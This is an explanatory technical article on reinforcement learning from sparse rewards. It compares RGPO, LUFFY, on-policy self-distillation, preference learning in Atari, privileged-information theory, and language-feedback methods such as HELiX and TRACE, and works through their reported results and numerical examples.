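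If an unaided attempt succeeds with probability p and a guided one with probability s, replacing unaided attempts with guided ones raises the chance of finding a success whenever s is greater than p. For example, with p = 0.1% and s = 20%, eight unaided attempts have a 0.8% chance of finding a success, while four unaided and four guided attempts have a 59% chance. With four unaided attempts per problem, hints tend to shrink once p passes about 16%, because at least one of the four is then more likely than not to succeed.

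Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for the best competing method.

The test for accepting an answer checks the result and the format but not the reasoning. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. The accepted answer, 36, is correct, but the model reaches it through an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers, which RGPO then trains the model to repeat.

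### Why seven answers were enough

Phan and colleagues also tested RGPO in a simulation where they could calculate success probabilities exactly. Each problem is a short series of decisions, each with 16 options. The decisions come from 40 types that recur across problems. The learner begins with a good chance of getting 32 of the types right but guesses uniformly on the other eight.

A hard problem contains four of these difficult decisions, so an unaided attempt that works through them has less than a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. At first, the learner skips the decisions in a fifth of its attempts and guesses one of 100 possible answers. About one unaided attempt in 500 therefore succeeds, but the learner learns nothing about the decisions from a lucky guess. The reference solution gives the wrong option for three of the eight types of difficult decision. When the learner sees a step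 of the solution, it follows that step 70% of the time.

| Training | Success on new hard problems, without hints |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| GRPO, plus updates on attempts made with hints | 0.4% |
| GRPO, plus copying the reference solution | 12.8% |
| RGPO, keeping every guided answer | 12.8% |
| RGPO, always with the full solution | 1.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

The learner also copied mistakes in the reference. When RGPO always showed it the full solution, including the final answer, it evidently memorised answers, since it solved 71.2% of the hard training problems but fell to the level of guessing on new ones.

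RGPO accepted only 7.4 guided answers per run on average. So few were enough mainly because the hard problems all draw on the same eight difficult decisions. Seven or eight accepted answers can contain about 30 correct examples of these decisions, an average of nearly four for each.

The updates were also very large. If each option has its own adjustable score, as the setup suggests, one accepted answer can raise a correct option's score by about 60 (the learning rate of 64 times 15/16), which makes that option almost certain to be chosen.

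The learner also didn't have to learn everything from accepted answers. Once it knows three of a problem's four difficult decisions, it can guess the fourth correctly about once in 16 attempts. A group of four unaided attempts then includes at least one success up to 23% of the time, and the learner can learn the rest from ordinary reward, including decisions that the reference gets wrong.

The simulation illustrates why checking guided answers matters, but seven is not a realistic estimate of how many a language model needs. A language model doesn't learn a reasoning step so completely from one example, and most problems don't consist of eight recurring decisions.

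### Rewarding resemblance to a demonstration

RGPO never trains on the reference solution itself. Other methods use demonstrations directly while the model also learns from its own attempts. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, did this for simulated robots. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's actions from the demonstrator's. It outputs D(s, a), the probability that action a in state s came from the learner. The learner then receives the reward

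r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × log D(s, a)

D is below 1, so the added term is a bonus, and it grows as the action looks more like the demonstrator's. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.01 for an action that the discriminator attributes to the learner with 90% confidence, and 0.23 if that confidence is 10%. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

In most tests, the learner had one mediocre demonstration and a sparse reward, such as a point for each unit of distance walked. On a two-legged walking task, the demonstration scored 1,701 on the original dense reward, and the trained learner scored 7,687. An ordinary learner trained on the dense reward itself scored 6,717. A method that only imitated the demonstrations generally did not outperform them.

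The bonus changes the reward, which Christiano advised against, and a constant λ keeps that change throughout training. A learner that surpasses its demonstration therefore loses some of the bonus. This did little harm on the robot tasks, but text is harder because the same unfinished email rarely recurs, whereas robots repeatedly pass through similar positions. A discriminator with few demonstrations could therefore memorise them.

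### Why unlikely tokens are hard to learn from

For language models, developers usually include the demonstration directly in the update. LUFFY, a 2025 method, replaces one attempt in each group with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A group of eight that would have contained only failures then has one success, with an advantage of 2.65.

The learner didn't write that success, however, and the policy gradient is an average over texts that the learner writes. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the demonstration's contribution by

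w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where μ is the probability that the demonstrator gives to the text. Suppose an email can open in two ways, and the learner and the demonstrator have opposite habits:

| Opening word | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately" | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |
| "Thanks" | 1% | 99% | 99 |

The average weight over many demonstrations is 1, as it should be. But on average, only one demonstration in 100 opens with "Thanks", and it gets a weight of 99, while the other 99 get weights close to 0. With ten demonstrations, there is a 90% chance that none opens with "Thanks", which makes the update negligible. If one does, the update is very large. A text's weight is the product of the weights for each choice in it, so three such choices in a row give weights between about one millionth and one million.

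Even an unlimited supply of demonstrations wouldn't solve the sparse-reward problem. Weighting them correctly gives a less noisy estimate of the learner's own policy gradient, but that gradient is tiny when success is rare.

A developer can leave out the weights, which turns the method into ordinary imitation and makes the update for "Unfortunately" 99 times as large. A developer can also treat the demonstration as if the learner had written it, in which case GRPO's clipping applies. With a clipping limit of 20%, the training objective stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%.

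LUFFY tries to avoid rigid imitation by adjusting how strongly the demonstration affects each update, which Phan and colleagues call policy shaping. When Liao and colleagues ran LUFFY's published code on their training problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.7%, slightly above the 41.1% it reached with GRPO. The other two models scored lower than they had before training, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 17.8% to 14.7% and Qwen3-4B from 65.8% to 60.6%. Llama's output became highly random, and Qwen3's reward collapsed early in training.

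Liao and colleagues blame the difference in style between the two models. Fine-tuning on the same solutions did even worse, which fits this explanation. But they were testing a competing method and matched only its batch size and number of steps to their own method's, so better settings might have helped.

*ADHint* (2025) trains on the tokens of a partial solution and limits each token's contribution to the update according to how uncertain the model is at that token. A moderate limit worked best. Including tokens with very high or very low uncertainty moved the model far from its starting point, while too strict a limit kept the model from learning much from the solution.

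### A teacher that scores every token

A teacher's advice can also apply to the learner's own text, which avoids importance weights. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes an attempt, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Token t gets the advantage

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the text before it. If the learner opens an email with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 40% and the teacher 2%, the token gets an advantage of −3.0. If it opens with "Unfortunately", at 5% for the learner and 50% for the teacher, the token gets +2.3.

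The average of A_t over the learner's choices equals the negative KL divergence from the learner to the teacher. No attempt has to succeed, so eight failed emails can still produce a useful update.

The teacher can be the same model with a demonstration d in its prompt. This is self-distillation, and the advantage becomes

A_t = log π(y_t | x, d, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

A token scores well if the model is more likely to write it after reading the demonstration. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, two papers from 2026, belong to this line of work. The method depends on the model's ability to use the demonstration, because every advantage is zero if the demonstration doesn't change the model's predictions.

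The teacher also has information that the learner lacks. Suppose three demonstrations show how to decline the same meeting, each with a different excuse: a dentist appointment, travel or another meeting. Suppose also that after reading one of them, the model assigns a probability of 90% to that excuse, 1% to each of the other two, and 8% to giving no excuse.

Ordinary imitation of these three teachers would reproduce their average probabilities, about 31% for each excuse and 8% for none. Distillation with the formula above instead produces the normalised geometric mean, about 21% for each excuse and 37% for none. Each excuse gets a very low score from two of the teachers, while giving no excuse gets a moderate score from all three. Self-distillation can therefore favour a reply that doesn't depend on the hidden information, although the learner still invents an excuse most of the time.

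Phan and colleagues object that training needs an extra pass to get the teacher's probabilities for every token. RGPO needs only finished answers and their scores.

### Eleven methods on one set of problems

Comparisons between these methods usually come from papers that propose one of them, and the models and problems differ from paper to paper. Fu trained Qwen2-VL-2B in eleven ways on the same hard visual mathematics problems. Every run had 500 steps, with 256 problems per step and four attempts per problem.

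Before training, Fu checked that hints could help. Giving the untrained model half of a reference solution raised its accuracy on these problems from 7.2% to 34.4%.

The hint methods began with part of a reference solution and phased it out over 300 steps. Two of them also trained the model to imitate the hint's tokens, as UFT does. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Two methods used a critic instead of hints or a teacher. Another language model judged the answers without being shown which method had produced them.

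The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 800 similar problems that Fu kept out of training and on DynaMath, a separate set of 477 problems:

| Training | Similar hard problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 25.8 |
| GRPO | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| Fading hints | 51.4 | 31.2 |
| Fading hints, imitation weight 0.001 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| Fading hints, imitation weight 0.002 | 52.4 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with fading teacher scores | 49.6 | 30.6 |
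| Fading hints and fading teacher scores | 49.4 | 30.8 |
| GRPO with teacher scores on failures only | 40.8 | 29.1 |
| Teacher scores alone | 40.5 | 29.1 |
| Teacher scores alone, from the teacher's prefixes | 38.8 | 28.1 |
| Critic that predicts one number | 39.2 | 27.0 |
| Critic that predicts a distribution | 53.6 | 31.9 |

Rare successes slowed GRPO down, but it still did surprisingly well given how many of its groups failed at the start. Fading hints added about ten points on the similar problems. In an earlier round of the project, which used easier problems, the share of failed groups fell from 77% to about 30% during ordinary training, and hints brought no significant gain.

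Starting from a partial solution was the useful part of the hint method. Training the model to imitate the hint's tokens made no significant difference on the similar problems, although Liu and colleagues had found that small models needed this imitation term. Fu tried only very small weights for the term, so a larger weight might have had more effect. Combining hints with teacher scores didn't help either, probably because both solve the same early problem of finding a first success.

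According to Fu, the weaker methods did worse because their help never reached the policy. The clearest case is the critic. When it predicted a single number, its errors started out far larger than those of a constant guess. When it spread its prediction over 101 possible values, it started out about as accurate as a constant guess. Switching to the second version added 14.4 points.

The explanation for distillation is less convincing. Fu argues that a learner can't surpass its teacher by imitation alone, and the teacher solved 27.9% of the training problems. But the learner trained on teacher scores alone solved 40.5% of the similar problems. Unless the two figures come from different scoring or sampling, the teacher's success rate didn't limit the learner's.

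Teacher scores helped when Fu combined them with reward, applied them to all attempts and phased them out, but not when Fu applied them only to failures and never phased them out. The two versions differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. After seeing the results, Fu also sorted the methods into those that delivered their help and those that didn't, which makes the general rule partly circular.

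Each method was trained only once, and repeated runs of GRPO in the earlier round had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The gaps of eight points or more between the stronger and weaker methods on the similar problems are probably real, but the order among the stronger methods is not reliable. On DynaMath, the worst of the stronger methods beat the best of the weaker ones by 1.5 points, or seven problems.

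The ranking also depended on the test. The critic that predicted one number was the worst of the trained methods on DynaMath but came first on an older test set that Fu had used as a general check. Most of the older set is multiple-choice questions on which every method scored close to chance. Fu suspects that models scored higher on it if they kept guessing with a single letter.

All eleven runs used the same 2-billion-parameter model. A stronger model might make better use of a teacher's scores, or might need no hints on these problems. Fu plans to repeat the comparison with more training runs.

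## What would a learner need to use any kind of side information?

Each method so far uses one kind of help. A developer can cut a worked solution into prefixes or have a stronger model score tokens, but neither method has any use for a remark such as "you're overcomplicating this". Christiano hoped that algorithms would eventually learn how to use whatever help is available. The failures of existing methods suggest six things such a learner would have to do:

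1. Keep the reward separate from the hint. Otherwise it may settle for emails that match the hint but never decline the meeting.
2. Accept help in many forms, because people often have a video, a criticism or a preference but no worked solution.
3. Work out what a hint implies about reward. "Too long" is useless to a learner that can't tell which emails would avoid the complaint.
4. Check hints against reward and discount bad ones. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, learners that skipped this check copied the reference solution's mistakes.
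5. Turn success with help into success without it.
6. Ask for the most useful help relative to its cost, because people's time is limited.

### Game videos and preferences

In 2018, Yusuf Aytar and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents on difficult Atari games using YouTube videos of people playing. A video shows the screen but not the buttons the player pressed, so unlike with an ordinary demonstration, the agent had no actions to copy. The videos also differed from the agent's version of the game in colour, size and timing.

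The researchers first trained a network to predict how far apart in time two frames were, which taught it to represent what changes as a game progresses. They then placed checkpoints along one video and gave the agent a bonus whenever its screen came close enough to the next checkpoint, as measured by the network. The agent scored 41,098 in Montezuma's Revenge, a score that Salimans and Chen later beat.

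This method assumes that following the video brings the agent closer to reward. If the player in the video wanders off, the agent earns a bonus for doing the same. The bonus was also never removed during training, so the hint was part of the reward.

In the other project, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined two kinds of help on nine games. The agent never saw the game's score. It began by imitating an expert's recordings. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a second network learned to predict the choices:

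P(annotator prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first clip is 73%. The agent trained on these rewards while the comparisons continued. In most experiments, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of the annotator.

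The agent learned the goal from the preferences, and the demonstrations helped it reach that goal. With preferences alone, it made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because comparing two clips of aimless play gives it very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person can communicate only a few hundred bits an hour through preferences. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

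Demonstrations and preferences also each did harm in one game. In Enduro, a racing game, the expert played rather badly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. The training objective favoured the expert's actions until the end of training, which probably made the problem worse. In Private Eye, adding preferences made the agent play much worse than imitation alone did, unless the researchers also labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones. The agent couldn't detect either problem, because nothing in its training compared the demonstrations or preferences with the true score.

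### How far should a learner trust a hint?

Suppose one of a million options earns a reward, and a hint lists 1,000 options. The list includes the rewarded option with probability 0.9. The learner can try one option at a time:

| Strategy | Average tries if the hint is right | Average tries if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the list | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Try the list first, then the rest | 500 | 500,500 |
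| Try only the list | 500 | never succeeds |

Trying the list first takes about 50,500 tries on average (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 500,500). A wrong hint adds only about 500 tries rather than 1,000, because the learner doesn't have to try the 1,000 listed options again later. A learner that tries only the options on the list fails one time in ten.

The hint doesn't have to be very reliable. Trying the list first saves time if the list includes the rewarded option more than 0.1% of the time, which is how often 1,000 options picked at random would include it.

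Research on algorithms with untrusted predictions addresses problems like this. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, describe the aim as near-optimal performance when predictions are good and the usual worst-case performance when they are bad. Researchers call the first property consistency and the second robustness, terms that *Tree Search With Predictions* (2026) credits to Lykouris and Vassilvitskii.

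Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024), in *Search Games with Predictions*, worked out the best possible trade-off between the two for a search through boxes. Their searcher starts with the predicted boxes with probability α and with the others the rest of the time. Applied to the million options, their formulas give

- 500.5 + (1 − α) × 999,000 tries on average if the hint is right
- 499,500.5 + α × 1,000 tries on average if it is wrong

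Lowering α adds 999 tries when the hint is right for every one it saves when the hint is wrong, so hedging this way is worthwhile only if the hint is almost useless.

This approach requires no assumption about how often the hint is right. The learner only has to recognise a success when it finds one, which an outcome reward makes possible.

The article *algorithms with predictions*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that performance should decline smoothly as predictions get worse. For example, an ordinary search of a sorted list of a million entries takes about 20 comparisons. A learner with a predicted position can start there and double its distance at each step until it passes the target. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (2024) gives the number of comparisons as proportional to the logarithm of the prediction's error, so the search takes about seven comparisons when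 the prediction is off by eight places.

That works because every comparison shows which way to go. With a sparse reward, a failed attempt gives no direction, so a hint that is nearly right may be no more useful than one that is completely wrong.

### When a correct hint can still fail

A learner can try every option on a list of 1,000, but it can't try every proof that uses a suggested theorem. It may also make a mistake even when it has the right theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues study a similar case, in which a searcher sometimes opens the right box but overlooks the target. If the searcher fully trusts a wrong prediction of where the target is, it keeps reopening the same boxes and never finishes.

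Suppose a hint is right with probability 0.9. An attempt that follows a right hint succeeds 5% of the time, an attempt that follows a wrong one never does, and an unaided attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time either way:

| Strategy | Average attempts if the hint is right | Average attempts if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the hint | 20 | never succeeds |
| Alternate between following and ignoring it | about 40 | about 2,000 |
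| Follow it 119 times, then ignore it | about 22 | about 1,120 |

The number 119 comes from Bayes' rule, which shows how failures should lower the learner's confidence. After n failed attempts with the hint, the probability that it is right is

0.9 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.1)

After 119 failures, this falls just below 2%. Following the hint then succeeds less than 2% × 5% = 0.1% of the time, so unaided attempts are better.

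To stop at the right moment, a learner must know all three success rates and the hint's reliability. Alternating needs none of this information but takes about twice as long as the better of the two pure strategies. POPE's equal mix of guided and unguided prompts is similar to alternating, although Qu and colleagues introduced it to help the model transfer what it learns, not to guard against bad hints.

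### What does a hint imply?

Bayes' rule also describes how a learner should interpret a hint in the first place:

P(option earns reward | hint) ∝ P(option earns reward) × P(hint | option earns reward)

The last factor links the hint to reward through the chance that the source would have given this hint if this option were the rewarded one. In the million-option example, the rule makes each listed option about 9,000 times as likely as each unlisted one. That result depends on the figure of 0.9, which someone had to supply, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for a hint like "you're overcomplicating this".

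A learner can estimate a source's reliability from experience. If it starts with a uniform prior over the source's reliability and finds that 18 of the first 20 lists included the rewarded option, Bayes' rule gives a 19/22, or 86%, chance that the next list will too. However, the learner can confirm that a list was right only by finding the rewarded option, so it gets little evidence about reliability when success is rare.

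Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, address this problem for text. Their learner tries an action, reads a comment and never sees the reward. It considers many hypotheses, each of which is a description of the task complete enough to determine both the rewards and the comments. They make three assumptions:

- The learner can work out the reward of any action under any given hypothesis.
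- It has a verifier, which scores how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a comment.
- On average, the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other does.

In one example of a verifier, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and the verifier returns "match", the probability can't be 0, but it could still be either 0.1 or 0.5.

Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the longest sequence of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still in doubt after the comments on all the earlier ones. They calculate how it grows for a solution of L steps with S options per step. The last column ignores constant factors and applies their formulas to the earlier task of ten decisions with five options each:

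| What the comment contains | Difficulty | L = 10, S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 9.8 million |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

Just pointing out the learner's first mistake removes almost all of the difficulty. A demonstration removes the rest, but the critic has to know the whole solution to give one.

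They also prove that if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward, learning from comments is no harder by this measure than learning from reward. But the measure can exaggerate the difficulty. If a comment names the best action and reveals nothing else about rewards, the measure can be infinite, even though the learner only has to follow the advice.

Their algorithm, HELiX, handles that case. In the version for language models, it works as follows:

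1. The model writes several hypotheses that fit the comments so far.
2. For each hypothesis, it proposes the best action.
3. It scores every proposed action under every hypothesis.
4. If one action scores highest under all of them, the learner takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis.

With Claude Sonnet 3.5, HELiX earned more reward than ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not produce varied and plausible hypotheses or score actions fairly.

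The assumption about comments is also strong. Occasional errors do no lasting harm, but a critic that is consistently wrong can lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis. Since the learner never observes the reward, it has nothing to check the critic against. A learner with even a sparse outcome reward could eventually detect that following the critic never leads to success.

### Keeping the benefit after the hint is gone

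Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, study help that is available only during training. They give the example of a program that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or not. During training, the program gets a pathologist's written report with each image. Afterwards, it gets only the image.

Vapnik and Akshay Vashist reported in 2009 that such privileged information can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. With n examples, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n if some available rule classifies every training example correctly, but if no rule does, the excess over the training error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring other factors, about 320 examples in the first case then do as much as 100,000 in the second.

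Vapnik and Izmailov attribute the gap to extra unknowns. When no rule is perfect, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) has to estimate each example's slack, which is how far the example falls short of a clear classification. If a teacher supplied the slacks of the best rule, the learner would no longer have to estimate them, and the faster rate would return.

A real teacher doesn't know the slacks, but an explanation may help the learner predict them. For example, a report that describes an image as ambiguous suggests a large slack. The theory therefore assumes that a fairly simple function of the explanation predicts which examples are hard. Even then, the faster rate requires further conditions. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) sets out such conditions, and *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) also describes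 the improvement as conditional.

These results are about learning from labelled examples, so they don't address how to find a first success. But they show that an explanation can be valuable even if the learner never sees another explanation.

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what extra information could offer a learner from what the learner keeps once the information is gone. The potential gain is the difference in error rate between a learner that always has the information, even after training, and one that never has it.

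To get any of that gain, the developer needs a way to convert a rule that uses both inputs into one that uses only the ordinary input, and a bad conversion can lose all of it. One option is to average the rule's predictions over all possible values of the missing information.

Bokov and colleagues estimate the potential before training. Let r be a rule's error rate on the training data, and let λ set how heavily errors count. They compute

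Z = the average of e^(−λr) over all rules, weighted by prior plausibility

once for rules that use the extra information and once for rules that don't. Suppose one rule in ten makes no errors with the information, one in 1,000 makes none without it, and all other rules are wrong half the time. With λ = 20, the two values of Z are about 0.1 and 0.001. The difference between their natural logarithms is about 4.6. A positive difference means that the learner with the information has the better guaranteed error rate, although its actual error rate may not be lower. In tests on two kinds of small statistical model, the difference tracked the improvement on new data.

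The distinction between potential and realised gains helps explain some results with language models. When Fu gave an untrained model half of each solution, the jump in accuracy measured the potential gain. Fan and colleagues' model always trained with hints and did worse without them, so it didn't realise the hints' potential. Some potential can't be realised, as in the earlier example, where no conversion can recover the dentist's appointment from the meeting request alone.

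Bokov and colleagues assume that the extra information doesn't depend on the learner. The assumption holds for a pathologist's report but not for SAGE's hints, which the learner itself writes after failing.

### Which help is worth asking for?

A learner could also choose what help to ask for. Suppose it could ask a reliable person whether the rewarded option is in a particular half of those remaining. Twenty answers would find one option in a million, replacing about 500,000 tries. Each answer would save about 25,000 tries on average, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less effort than that. With only 1,000 options left, ten answers would replace about 500 tries, or about 50 each. The same kind of question can therefore be worth asking early in the search but not later.

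Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a general rule for such choices. At each step, the learner picks the action, or random mixture of actions, that minimises

(expected regret)² / (expected information about which action is best)

Regret here is the reward lost at that one step. If asking for help counts as an action and the person's time counts as lost reward, the learner can use the rule to compare asking for help with making another attempt.

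In one of their examples, a single button pays 1 and all the other ordinary buttons pay nothing. There is also a special button, which pays 1/(2k) if button k is the winner. It is never the best button, but its payment identifies the one that is. With 1,000 ordinary buttons:

| Action | Expected regret | Information in bits | Regret² per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press an ordinary button | 0.999 | 0.011 | about 88 |
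| Press the special button | 0.996 | 9.97 | about 0.1 |

Information-directed sampling presses the special button once and then always wins. Two popular methods, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, choose only actions that might be the best, so they never press it and instead rule out ordinary buttons one at a time. A request for help is like the special button because it doesn't earn the reward itself.

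The rule counts only information about which action is best. In another example, a shop can show a customer any selection of products, and the customer picks a favourite. Showing everything always gives the best result, but a learner that valued all information equally might hide the customer's favourite to find out what comes second. Similarly, a learner that needs one acceptable refusal has no reason to ask which of a hundred good ones the overseer likes most.

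To use the rule, the learner must start with a probability for each way the world might be and know what it would observe in each case. The calculation can take a lot of computation when there are many actions, and in language generation every possible text is an action. Methods that need less computation don't always work. Ibarz and colleagues note that choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty had been no better than choosing them at random, and that it slowed training.

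### How close do language models come?

A language model with a hint in its prompt meets two of the requirements fairly well. It can read a formula, a criticism, a preference or part of a proof, and it learned a lot in pretraining about what such hints usually imply. In Ran and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model that had rarely solved certain problems wrote working programs after reading the correct formula.

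Checking hints is harder. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, tested a method called TRACE on tasks in which a user has several hidden requirements, such as a film's decade and genre. Complaints like "I wanted something from the 90s" may reveal a requirement, but a program can misread them. TRACE therefore treats each reading as a proposal:

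1. It adds the proposed requirement to those it has already accepted.
2. It shows the user several recommendations that meet them all.
3. If any reply contradicts these requirements, it drops the proposal. If the proposal survives a fixed number of tests, TRACE accepts it for good.

If each reply has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong proposal, a wrong proposal has a 70% chance of passing one test and a 17% chance of passing five. As with the list of 1,000 options, the hint determines what the learner tries first but not what it accepts as correct.

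Li and colleagues deliberately replaced some of the readings with false ones and compared TRACE with a method that accepted every reading at once. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a successful film recommendation:

| False readings | TRACE | Accepting every reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

TRACE also beat methods that put the same feedback into a small language model's prompt and let the model decide what to do. With 20 recommendations allowed, TRACE succeeded in 73% of runs and the best prompting method in 42%. With 60 allowed, TRACE succeeded in 86% and the best prompting method in only 48%.

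The false readings didn't affect the component that detects contradictions, which followed fixed rules. When Li and colleagues had a language model detect contradictions in a simpler version of the method, the share of runs with any success fell from 57% to 21%. TRACE also tests a requirement only against further comments from the same user, so if the user consistently describes the wrong film, every test will confirm the mistake.

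Even a correctly understood hint may not lead to success. In a travel-planning test, two language models generated plans for the same 50 requests. With TRACE, Qwen3-4B identified all of the user's requirements for 84% of requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a more recent model, did so for 86%. But only 16% of Qwen3-4B's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

TRACE and HELiX also don't change the model's parameters, so the model loses the benefit once the hint and the conversation leave its prompt. Self-distillation and RGPO train the benefit into the model, and RGPO also checks each guided answer against reward. Phan and colleagues tested RGPO only with pieces of reference solutions, but the check doesn't depend on the form of the hint, so a developer could use criticism or advice instead, as long as it led to at least one success.

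None of these methods lets the model decide what help to request. TRACE chooses which requirement to test next, but the developer sets the number of tests. With 20 recommendations allowed, 78% of runs succeeded with three tests per proposal and 73% with five, because the extra tests used up too many recommendations. A learner that weighed the value of each test against the recommendations it uses could adjust the number itself.
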